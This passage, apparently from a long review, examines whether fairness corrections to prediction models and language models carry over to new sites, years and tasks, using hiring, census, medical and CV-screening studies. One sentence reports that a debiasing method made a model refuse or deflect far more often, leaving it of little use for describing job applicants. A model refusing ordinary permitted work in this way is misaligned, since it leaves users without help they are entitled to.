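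To use these formulas, a company needs to know each group's rates at the old site, a realistic limit on how much each group could change, and which kind of shift it faces. The limit is the weak point because the theory doesn't supply it, and a company that guesses too low will be falsely reassured. The company can estimate V from feature data at the new site, but it needs local outcomes or judgement to set a limit on the change in base rates.

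The company also cannot add the two limits together if features and base rates both change. Chen and colleagues say that such compound shifts require further information about the populations in between. In US census data, they found that states differed mostly in features, while changes within a state over time were mostly in the outcome, though neither matched the assumptions exactly.

### Why the measures cannot all hold

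At the old warehouse, the program satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once, which was possible only because the groups had equal base rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a well-known version of this result after a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Critics pointed out that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Others replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both claims can be true. The paper considers three conditions: calibration in each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold together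 only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) strengthens this. It considers three properties a score can have: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful score has even two of these properties unless it is perfect.

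A formula that Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, take from earlier work makes the conflict concrete:

FPR = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

Suppose the company wants to raise precision for group B at the new warehouse from 0.5 to 0.8, to match group A, while keeping the TPR at 0.8. The formula gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Group A's FPR is 0.20, so equal precision would violate equalized odds.

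Smola and Smola also calculate how much unfairness must remain. For yes-or-no decisions, they add the gap in positive rates to the gap in TPR or FPR, whichever is larger. The total can't be less than the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. At the new warehouse, that minimum is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The program's total is exactly 0.18, all from the gap in positive rates. The company could shift some of that gap into error rates, but it could reduce the total only by making the program less informative.

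Improving one measure does not always worsen another, because many systems start well above the minimum. Parikh and colleagues imposed demographic parity on several models using data with unequal base rates. On Dutch census data, this cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. For a model that detects fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, it cut both the parity gap, from 0.15 to 0.01, and the equalized odds gap, from 0.10 to 0.05.

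Exact equality is also more than most organisations ask for. Bell and colleagues calculated which combinations of error rates and precision are possible when each may differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many, provided that base rates differed by less than 20 points. In real datasets they then looked for lists of people that met all three conditions without losing precision, and often found them. However, they built these lists using the true outcomes, which a company doesn't have when it makes decisions, so the lists don't show that a developer could achieve this in practice. A small difference in base rates also didn't guarantee that such a list existed. For one result in Ukrainian exam data, the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students, and no length of list worked.

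Applying the conditions to different outputs is another way to avoid the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates, and the two requirements can be compatible.

### Correcting the thresholds at the new site

An organisation that needs demographic parity can try to restore it after moving a decision system to a new site. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for doing so that uses features and group membership from the new site but not outcomes, which may take months or years to arrive.

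The method first estimates each group's new base rate. At the new warehouse the program recommends 32% of group B. If its TPR is still 0.8 and its FPR still 0.2, the base rate must be (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20. The odds that a member of group B is a good worker have fallen to a quarter of their old value, so the method then divides the odds behind each of the group's scores by four, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.2. Finally, the company sets a threshold for each group so that both have the same positive rate, choosing the rate that should produce the fewest errors.

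In a simulation where base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 swapped places, the method reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%, and the equalized odds gap, here the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Choosing new thresholds without adjusting the scores gave a parity gap of 0.023, so the extra steps did little for parity. Their main benefit is letting the company estimate the program's accuracy before outcomes arrive. Asiaee and Aryan needed about 500 people per group to bring the parity gap below 0.05.

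The company must know each applicant's group and set a separate threshold for each group, so the legal objection to separate pass marks in US hiring applies here too. The base-rate estimate can also be wrong. Suppose half of group B's applicants at the new warehouse are good workers, but the program now finds only 44% of them. Its positive rate would be 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.32, the same as before. The method would again estimate a base rate of 0.20, and the company would conclude that group B had few good workers when the program was missing most of the good workers in that group.

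Only outcomes can show which explanation is right. Companies can check demographic parity on the first day, but they have to assume equalized odds holds until they observe outcomes, which they may never do for rejected applicants.

### When the outcome or the people change

The invariance theorem also assumes that "good worker" means the same thing at both warehouses. Suppose the base rate in group B is 0.5 at both and the applicants are alike, but supervisors at the new warehouse wrongly rate a fifth of group B's good workers as poor. Of every 100 people in group B, the records now show 40 good workers and 60 poor ones. The program recommends 32 of the 40, so the measured TPR is still 0.8. Among the 60, it recommends 10 of the 50 who are poor workers and 8 of the 10 whom supervisors misjudged. The measured FPR is therefore 18 out of 60, or 0.30, against 0.20 for group A. Equalized odds appears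 to fail only because of the supervisors' errors. If supervisors had made the same errors at both warehouses, a test at the old one would have shown the same gap, and a developer who adjusted the program to close it would have adapted the program to the supervisors' prejudice.

Human judgement can also enter through the features. Rotterdam's fraud model used caseworkers' impressions of welfare recipients, so new caseworkers could change the features even if the recipients' behaviour stayed the same. The theorem also covers only the program's output, not what people do with it. If the program recommends 80% of good workers in each group, but recruiters interview everyone recommended from group A and only three-quarters of those recommended from group B, good workers have an 80% chance of an interview in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

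A change in the relationship between features and outcomes can undo a mitigation or have the same effect as one, even if nobody intervenes. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where officials had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The county introduced a machine learning model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu measured the disparity as a slope. A slope of −0.43 means that when a home's price is 1% higher, the ratio of its assessed value to its sale price is about 0.43% lower. In Chicago, the new model removed about half of the disparity, although the statistical evidence was borderline in one of Liu's two main specifications.

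The model made no detectable difference in the southern suburbs, which had been as unequal as Chicago in 2017. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Assessed values stayed fixed between reassessments, so cheap homes became less overvalued, and the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county had reassessed anything. In 2023, prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the model's new values there were too high.

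House values are amounts of money, so the theorems about yes-or-no decisions don't apply to them directly. But the case shows that a before-and-after comparison at one site can make a change caused by the market look like an effect of the model, or hide a real improvement. Liu recommends that auditors check fairness again whenever prices in cheap and expensive areas start to diverge, even if the model hasn't changed.

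## Experiments with prediction models moved to new places and years

The theorems describe what follows if two populations differ in one specified way, but not how real places and years differ. To find out, researchers correct a model on data from one place or year and measure the gap between groups on data from another. The corrected model stays the same, so any change in the gap that is too large for chance must come from the data. Nobody acts on the predictions, so these experiments can't show whether a recruiter would follow a corrected score, or whether different people would apply once a company started using it.

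### US states and census years

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built datasets for such experiments from the American Community Survey, which US households must answer by law. They defined five yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job or has public health insurance. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers still use this data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, evaluates a model on 120 fairness tasks drawn from eight states.

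Ding and colleagues tested three methods aimed at demographic parity on the income task: rewriting the training data to hide group membership, adding a fairness constraint during training, and setting separate thresholds for each group after training. They first trained and tested within the same state. Rewriting the data reduced the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Separate thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Even a developer who applies a method separately in each state therefore can't expect the same reduction in the parity gap or the same loss of accuracy.

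Researchers adjusted a model's thresholds to achieve parity between racial groups in one US state, then ran it unchanged in the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap both varied substantially across states, and either could get better or worse.

Moving a model forward in time had much less effect. Ding and colleagues trained models on nationwide data from 2014, with and without each of the three mitigations, and tested them on every year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap hardly changed. With any of the three mitigations, a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018, so the mitigation transferred successfully.

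The two experiments are not fully comparable. The models tested in other states each used data from a single state, while the models tested in later years used data from the whole country. If the gap had grown in some states and shrunk in others, the national figure could have stayed the same. There was also no recession from 2014 to 2018. In Cook County, by contrast, uneven growth in house prices changed the disparity in property tax assessments within five years. Ding and colleagues left open why fairness was more stable over time than between states.

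A developer can avoid moving a model between states by building one for each. Ding and colleagues compared this approach with a single national model:

| Income task, results for the whole US | Accuracy | Parity gap, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| National model, no mitigation | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| National model, separate thresholds by race | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| State models, separate thresholds by race | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

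The state models were more accurate and came almost as close to parity. But the gaps in the table are national totals, and as with the pooled figures for pymetrics, a total close to zero doesn't mean that the gap is close to zero in every state.

### Changing only the definition of the outcome

When a model is moved to another state, features, base rates and much else change at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Ding and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment in which they changed only the income level that counted as high.

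More than 300 papers on fairness have used UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from a 1994 census survey, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. That was a high income in 1994, when the median was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and women by predicting that they earn $50,000 or less. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, but 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, whereas models used in practice often perform worse for disadvantaged groups.

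Ding and colleagues recovered the exact incomes from the original survey and moved the cut-off in steps from about $6,000 to $70,000. At each step they trained a new model and applied the same three kinds of mitigation. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, probably because the lower cut-off, being near the median, gives far more people a positive prediction, so closing the gap means changing more predictions. The side effects also varied with the cut-off. When the method that works during training enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose.

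The people and their features were the same at every step, so the definition of the outcome caused these differences. An employer could see a similar change after redefining a good worker, for instance from someone in the top half of supervisors' ratings to someone in the top tenth. The experiment doesn't show how well a finished model would work under a new definition, because Ding and colleagues retrained the model each time. It suggests that hundreds of papers tested their methods at a cut-off where making predictions fairer reduced accuracy unusually little.

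The meaning of a fixed cut-off can also change over time. Ding and colleagues compared a model built on the 1994 data with one built on a much larger dataset from 2018. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in 1994 and 14.8 in 2018, so it remained despite more data and the passage of time. However, about 37% of people in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000, so the two models were not predicting quite the same thing.

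### Skin conditions and intensive care

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested two medical models on new patients. They trained one to identify skin conditions from photographs, using about 12,000 cases from clinics in two US states, and counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other US cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. No bias mitigation had been applied to this model, so the result shows the loss of fairness it had without mitigation, rather than a mitigation that failed.

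The other model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues built it from the records of 17,641 patients in the general units of a Boston hospital, using 80% of them for training, and adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. They then tested it on patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. In the general units, the correction removed almost all of the equalized odds gap and cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it increased the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4. A correction for demographic parity removed almost all of the demographic parity gap in the general units but slightly widened it in the cardiac units.

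The original model's errors suggest why. Its largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units. But for patients aged 45 to 64, its predictions were less accurate than for other patients in the general units and more accurate in the cardiac units. A correction that helps this group in the general units could therefore add to an advantage it already has in the cardiac units. Comparing only the sizes of the gaps would have suggested that the correction would transfer.

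Schrouff and colleagues then tested what had changed between the two settings. They began with a diagram of which variables affect which others. In the skin example, age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all three affect the photographs. If a condition is more common among the Colombian patients, the reason might only be that they are older. The test reweights the patients until both datasets have the same mix of ages and sexes, then compares the conditions again. If a difference remains, something else about the place must have caused it. The same procedure works for the photographs, with reweighting by age, sex and condition.

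Everything in the diagram differed between the Colombian and US data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. Three conditions differed in frequency even after reweighting. The photographs also differed. Among women over 65 with one common condition, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. In intensive care, the patients' ages, sexes, existing illnesses and treatments differed, but Schrouff and colleagues found no significant difference in test results or length of stay after accounting for these factors.

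Real shifts are often mixed like this because one cause affects several variables. The reason for a patient's admission influences which illnesses and treatments appear in the records and how long the patient stays, but the model's inputs did not include that reason. A new camera could change both the photographs and the kinds of patients who get photographed. None of the theorems' conditions held in the skin example. One proposed remedy is to use only features that meet those conditions, but this would have left no features in the intensive care example.

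A hospital could run these tests before it installs a model if it has some local data. When Schrouff and colleagues split one dataset at random, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. They also detected a shift the researchers had created deliberately. But with few patients, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the tests are better at warning of a problem than at ruling one out. Their results also depend on whether the diagram is right.

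### Chest X-rays at outside hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer on a much larger scale than the single intensive care example, with 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The models were trained to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or to classify an X-ray as showing nothing wrong. Some used standard training, and others used methods intended to improve fairness or robustness. Yang and colleagues measured how much the rate of missed illness differed by age, sex, race, or sex and race combined, then repeated the measurement on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

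In Boston, the rate at which models with standard training missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed this gap with little loss of overall performance.

Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere by calculating a correlation across models for each of 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for a collapsed lung and combined sex and race, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three, so a fairness test in Boston was a reasonable guide for only about half of them. Overall performance transferred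 well in all 16, so a hospital can't assume that a model that is still accurate is also still fair. The evidence on race is more limited because only one outside dataset, from Stanford, recorded it.

A gap can also appear when a model gets worse for everyone but more so for one group. Yang and colleagues trained a model on the Stanford X-rays to recognise healthy patients, and it showed no significant difference between the sexes there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. Tightening the fairness constraint at Stanford would have achieved little, because there was almost no gap there. The developer needed a model that performed better on the new images of women.

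Hospitals usually have to choose a model before they have outside data. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston was not the best strategy. On average, models had smaller gaps outside Boston if their internal representation of an X-ray revealed little about the patient's age, sex or race. The most successful training method used a second network to predict the patient's group and trained the main model to make those predictions fail.

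Parikh and colleagues warn that if an illness is more common in one group, removing all information about the group can also remove information about the illness. This kind of correction produced the large equalized odds gap on the Dutch census data. The result from the X-ray study is an average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, so the method may still do harm in some of them. Even in Boston, models that had more equal error rates when recognising healthy patients had probabilities that were less equally reliable across groups.

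Few developers check for these problems. Yang and colleagues note that the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, does not require anyone to test a clinical AI model on outside data. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), tests at several outside sites are still uncommon. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that most studies give only overall performance, which hides differences between groups.

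### Preparing for an unknown population

An organisation without data from the new site can still ask how bad the gap might become. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose an audit that calculates the largest gap possible if people's features change by a limited amount. The people who matter most are those close to the pass mark, since a small change can reverse their result. In the simplest version, no one's features may move by more than a set distance, and "near" means within that distance of the pass mark:

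worst-case gap ≤ current gap + (share of all applicants near the pass mark) / (smaller group's share of applicants)

Suppose the warehouse company's program has a parity gap of 0.03, and 2% of all applicants are near the pass mark. If group B makes up half of the applicants, the limit is 0.03 + 0.02/0.50 = 0.07. If group B makes up a fifth, the limit is 0.03 + 0.02/0.20 = 0.13. The program is harder to certify when one group is small, because a few changed decisions have a large effect on that group's rate.

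The audit accounts for changes in features but assumes that group sizes and base rates stay the same, so it would not have covered the move to Colombia, where some skin conditions were more or less common. Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on applications for home equity loans by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people, training a model and comparing the audit's worst-case estimate with the gap in the full dataset. The estimate was usually higher, as intended. This shows that the audit can allow for sampling variation, but they did not test it on a model moved to another place or year.

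The audit leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, it can be too cautious, because a model can fail it over a shift that never happens. Like the theoretical limits, the result also depends on how far the organisation thinks features could move.

Taturyan and colleagues instead change the training to protect the model against changes in group sizes. Their method trains 30 models, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and blends them so that the overall rate of positive predictions stays close to a target whatever the mix. The blended model doesn't need a person's group as an input to make a prediction, so it avoids separate pass marks for each group.

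The models were trained on the income task in California and tested in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. Each correction method had to keep the parity gap within 0.01 on the Californian training data. The table gives averages across the new states, except for drift, which is the largest difference between the positive rate and the target in any one state.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Drift |
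|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Constraint during training | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Distributional stability (the new method) | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty (an earlier method for changing group sizes) | 65.1% | 0.006 | 0.403 |

The three corrections in the middle of the table transferred in part. They reduced the average gap by between a third and two-thirds compared with no correction, but it was still at least four times the tolerance. If the states had differed only in group sizes, the gap should have stayed close to its Californian value, so they must have differed in other ways too. The new method had the smallest drift, as it was designed to. Adjustment after training produced a smaller average parity gap, but its results varied much more from run to run. Shifty almost eliminated the gap but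 lowered accuracy by 10 points.

Distributional stability did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but it did in another. On UCI Adult, it lost more accuracy than rival methods when Taturyan and colleagues required a small parity gap. When they required equal true positive rates instead, all the methods were within half a point of each other.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also trained models in California, this time to predict public health insurance, and tested them in eight states including California. Three existing fairness methods performed almost the same as an uncorrected model in every state. A new method, which uses a mathematical tool from finance for limiting large losses, had the best fairness score in all eight. However, it did worse than the other methods in Florida, Georgia and Texas on F1, a measure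 that combines precision with the true positive rate. Insurance rates in those three states were very different from those in the other five.

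## Experiments on whether debiasing a language model carries over to its tasks

The prediction models in the previous section each did one job, but a language model does many, so a correction to it has to work across tasks as well as places. The warehouse company might use the same model to summarise CVs, rank applicants and answer their questions. If someone could remove the bias from the model itself, every tool built on it might become fairer, even at companies that have no data on race or sex and no staff to test for bias.

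In pretraining, a language model learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, often for one task. In prompting, a user describes the task in text without changing the model. Researchers disagree about how much a model's bias after pretraining affects what it does after fine-tuning or prompting.

### Correcting a model before fine-tuning

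In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on one dataset with a bias mitigation, then fine-tuned the resulting model on another dataset without one. One of the tasks was detecting hate speech. Detectors tend to flag harmless sentences that mention certain groups, such as "I am a Muslim", and the mitigation penalised the model for relying on the names of those groups.

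The table shows the bias of detectors for posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The score adds up how far the false positive rate for each group term is from the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias. "Earlier training" means training on the other dataset.

| Training | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training, no mitigation | 20.0 | 11.5 |
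| Earlier training without mitigation | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier training with mitigation | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Mitigation during the final training | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The corrected models were less biased, but most of the improvement came from the earlier training rather than the mitigation. On Gab, the difference between 14.0 and 12.2 was smaller than the typical variation between runs. A test on harmless New York Times sentences gave clearer evidence that mitigation helped. The Stormfront detector correctly left 77.0% of them unflagged with earlier training alone and 81.2% with mitigation. Mitigation during the final training removed far more bias on the table's measure, but each developer has to repeat it.

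Mitigation carried over less successfully to a very different task. Jin and colleagues reduced bias in a model that predicts occupations from short biographies, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 when the occupation training included no mitigation. The gap was smallest, at 8.0 points, when the model had no occupation training. Jin and colleagues concluded that mitigation can transfer, but warned that developers may still need to test for bias in the final task.

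Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also used RoBERTa, and one of their tasks was to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, they removed gender signals from the model's word representations, at up to 50 times the standard strength.

This weakened the model's own associations between pronouns and occupations but hardly changed its predictions after fine-tuning. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies had used "he" as those whose biographies had used "she". The pattern of gaps across occupations was nearly identical with the strongest mitigation and with none (a correlation of 0.96).

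The fine-tuning data explained most of the gaps. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the true positive rate for women relative to men was about 6.5% higher. Reducing the model's own bias as much as the mitigation did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in this relative rate. Even a model with no pretraining learned almost the same pattern of gaps from the biographies.

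Balancing the biographies to include equal numbers of men and women also barely changed the pattern. Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing leaves the wording around each occupation as it was. In their other task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, deleting every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data removed the original pattern of bias only if the model had no pretraining. A pretrained model had probably already learned that people often use the word as an insult.

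The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jin and colleagues debiased the model while training it on a task, and their clearest successes came when the next task was similar. Steed and colleagues edited word representations without training the model on any task. They regard Jin and colleagues' results as consistent with their own because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned.

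### Bias that remains after prompting

When a user only prompts a model, there is no fine-tuning that could overwrite its debiasing. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied this case with four larger models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. They used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, and checked which occupation the model linked to the pronoun. In half of the sentences, either answer was possible.

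Sivakumar and colleagues measured bias for each occupation as how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the bias is 50 percentage points. They measured the model's own bias by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two occupations as the next words, and its bias when prompted by asking a multiple-choice question. Earlier studies had often used unrelated measures for the two biases, which could make a real link between them look weak.

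The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model. By comparison, Steed and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.43 between RoBERTa's own bias and its bias in predicting occupations after fine-tuning. In separate questions about other attributes, the lowest correlation for any model was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means the pattern of bias stays the same, though its size may change. If biases of 60, 20 and −40 points became 30, 10 and −20, the correlation would be perfect even though every bias had halved. Something similar happened with the larger Llama model, whose average bias fell from 22 points to 10 when Sivakumar and colleagues prompted it. The high correlations are also less surprising because both measurements used the same sentences and occupations. A company that prompts a model to assess job applications is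 giving it a much less similar task.

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several prompts meant to reduce bias. On the smaller Llama model, asking it to explain possible stereotypes before answering, or to reconsider its answer, raised the average bias from 28 points to between 29 and 30. A more elaborate method first replaced gendered words with neutral placeholders, then asked again with the original words, and reduced the bias to about 6 points. Another prompt told the model the opposite of each stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table shows how closely each model's bias still followed its original pattern.

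| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral placeholders | Opposite stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Neutral placeholders substantially weakened the link in only one model. Opposite stereotypes did not break the pattern in Falcon and tended to reverse it in the other three. The smaller Llama model became more accurate on sentences that contradicted stereotypes (95%) than on those that matched them (80%), so the prompt replaced one bias with another. A developer who tested either prompt only on that model would have learned little about its effect on Falcon.

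Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts. Their evidence is weak, because the larger Llama model scored much higher on a reasoning test than the smaller one but responded less to neutral placeholders. All four models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether fine-tuning explains the conflict

The results probably conflict partly because fine-tuning changes the model, while prompting leaves its biases in place. However, several results don't fit this explanation.

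Jin and colleagues tested whether a correction lasts when fine-tuning can't change the corrected part of the model. In three experiments, they trained only the final layer, which makes the prediction. Bias fell in one and rose in the other two, so fine-tuning may not simply erase the correction. They suggest that a model that can't adapt relies more on crude cues, such as the mention of a group.

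Some fine-tuning also leaves bias largely intact. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions before they release it. Sivakumar and colleagues measured bias in Mistral and Falcon before and after this step and found that the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The content of the fine-tuning data may therefore matter more than whether the model is fine-tuned at all. A model learns a great deal about who does which job from hundreds of thousands of biographies labelled with occupations, but probably much less from general instructions.

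A correction can survive fine-tuning too. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training made the stereotypical answer less likely and the other more likely, and it added a penalty for any difference between them:

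penalty = (probability of stereotypical answer − probability of other answer)²

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.16. It falls to zero when the probabilities are equal and rises again if the other answer becomes more likely, which makes training less likely to reverse the bias. Another penalty kept the model's responses to neutral prompts close to the original.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the corrected models to predict credit risk, employment and income from people's records. Predictions were fairer between men and women in most settings, including after fine-tuning, and accuracy did not fall significantly. They chose the most accurate version of each model before measuring fairness, so they did not favour their method by picking the fairest one. Because they changed the model and then measured the effect on other tasks, their results are better evidence that debiasing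 carries over than the prompting study by Sivakumar and colleagues, who only compared biases in unmodified models and make no claim about cause.

The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so none isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Isolating it would require debiasing one model, then both fine-tuning and prompting it for the same task and measuring bias the same way each time.

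### Training on one bias and reducing others

A mitigation might also carry over from one kind of bias to another. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five practices that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype or taking the perspective of the person it targets. They used a language model to write examples that apply each practice to a biased statement in three steps, then fine-tuned other models on 500 of these examples at a time.

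In one experiment, all of the bias examples in the training were about gender. Bias also fell for other attributes, by up to 14.8 percentage points, and each of the five practices had a positive effect on average. This is encouraging for an organisation that can't collect training examples for every group. It is plausible because imagining a counterexample works the same way for a stereotype about age as for one about gender.

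However, the training contributed little in the main experiments, which covered all the attributes. Raj and colleagues measured three models on six benchmark scores each. Training alone clearly reduced bias in two of the 18 comparisons, clearly increased it in one and had no clear effect in 15. Asking a model without this training to revise its first answer using one of the practices worked much better, clearly reducing bias in 13 comparisons. But revision has to be repeated for every answer, so every tool would have to include it, and it doubles the time needed for each answer.

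The effect of revision also depended on the subject of the sentence. Raj and colleagues had the smallest model continue sentences about people from different groups. Revision reduced the share of negative descriptions from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how others regarded the person, but increased it from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about the person's occupation. The combined share fell only slightly, from 10.7% to 10.3%.

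In another writing test, training and revision together cut a harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a six-point scale. But a score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and a model that avoids harmful statements by refusing to answer is of little use for describing job applicants.

### Benchmark questions and hiring tasks

Much of this evidence comes from question-answering benchmarks, which test something quite different from decisions about applicants. In one question that Raj and colleagues used, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that there is not enough information. A model can do well on such questions by learning to decline when a question gives only people's gender, but a screening tool has a whole CV and must prefer some applicants to others. The benchmark also states gender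 openly, whereas an application may reveal it through a name or membership of a women's chess club. Benchmark scores also don't include selection rates, which are needed to check whether a tool would pass the four-fifths rule. Experiments on anti-bias instructions and activation editing are closer to real screening because they ask models whom to interview.

Even within hiring, bias differs between tasks. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two tasks that companies told them they use: ranking CVs against a job advertisement and summarising shortlisted candidates' CVs. They added names associated with Black or white men or women to otherwise identical CVs. They did not test a mitigation, but their results show the biases one would have to address.

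For summaries, Seshadri and colleagues compared qualities such as length and how positive the text was. Changing the applicant's apparent race produced statistically significant differences in up to 20% of their tests, while changing the apparent gender produced almost none. For rankings, they counted how often an applicant dropped off the shortlist after a change of name, which happened about 32% of the time for both gender and race. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that ranking is more biased than summarising. But an auditor who checked only the summaries would have found almost no sensitivity to gender and missed the sensitivity to gender in the rankings.

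Some of that sensitivity had causes other than gender or race. Swapping names within the same group, such as one white woman's name for another's, removed about as many applicants as swapping names between groups. With a ranking model from Mistral, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. The 32% figures therefore overstate discrimination, and a correction aimed only at gender and race would leave much of the instability.

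The results also differed consistently between groups. In Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top five applicants from that group, while the opposite change removed 28%. When Seshadri and colleagues also changed activities and awards that hint at a person's background, the share of applicants who dropped out of the top five rose by another 16 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to white.

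The favoured group depended on the ranking model. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group among the top 10% of CVs for 73% of job advertisements, and white women for 5%. With a model from Cohere, white women were the largest group for 48% and Black men for 4%. An adjustment that raised white women's scores could therefore narrow a gap in one model and widen one in the other. If the company used separate models for ranking and summarising, as in this experiment, correcting the summarising model would not help applicants who never reached the shortlist.

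## Experiments on anti-bias instructions in simple and realistic hiring tests

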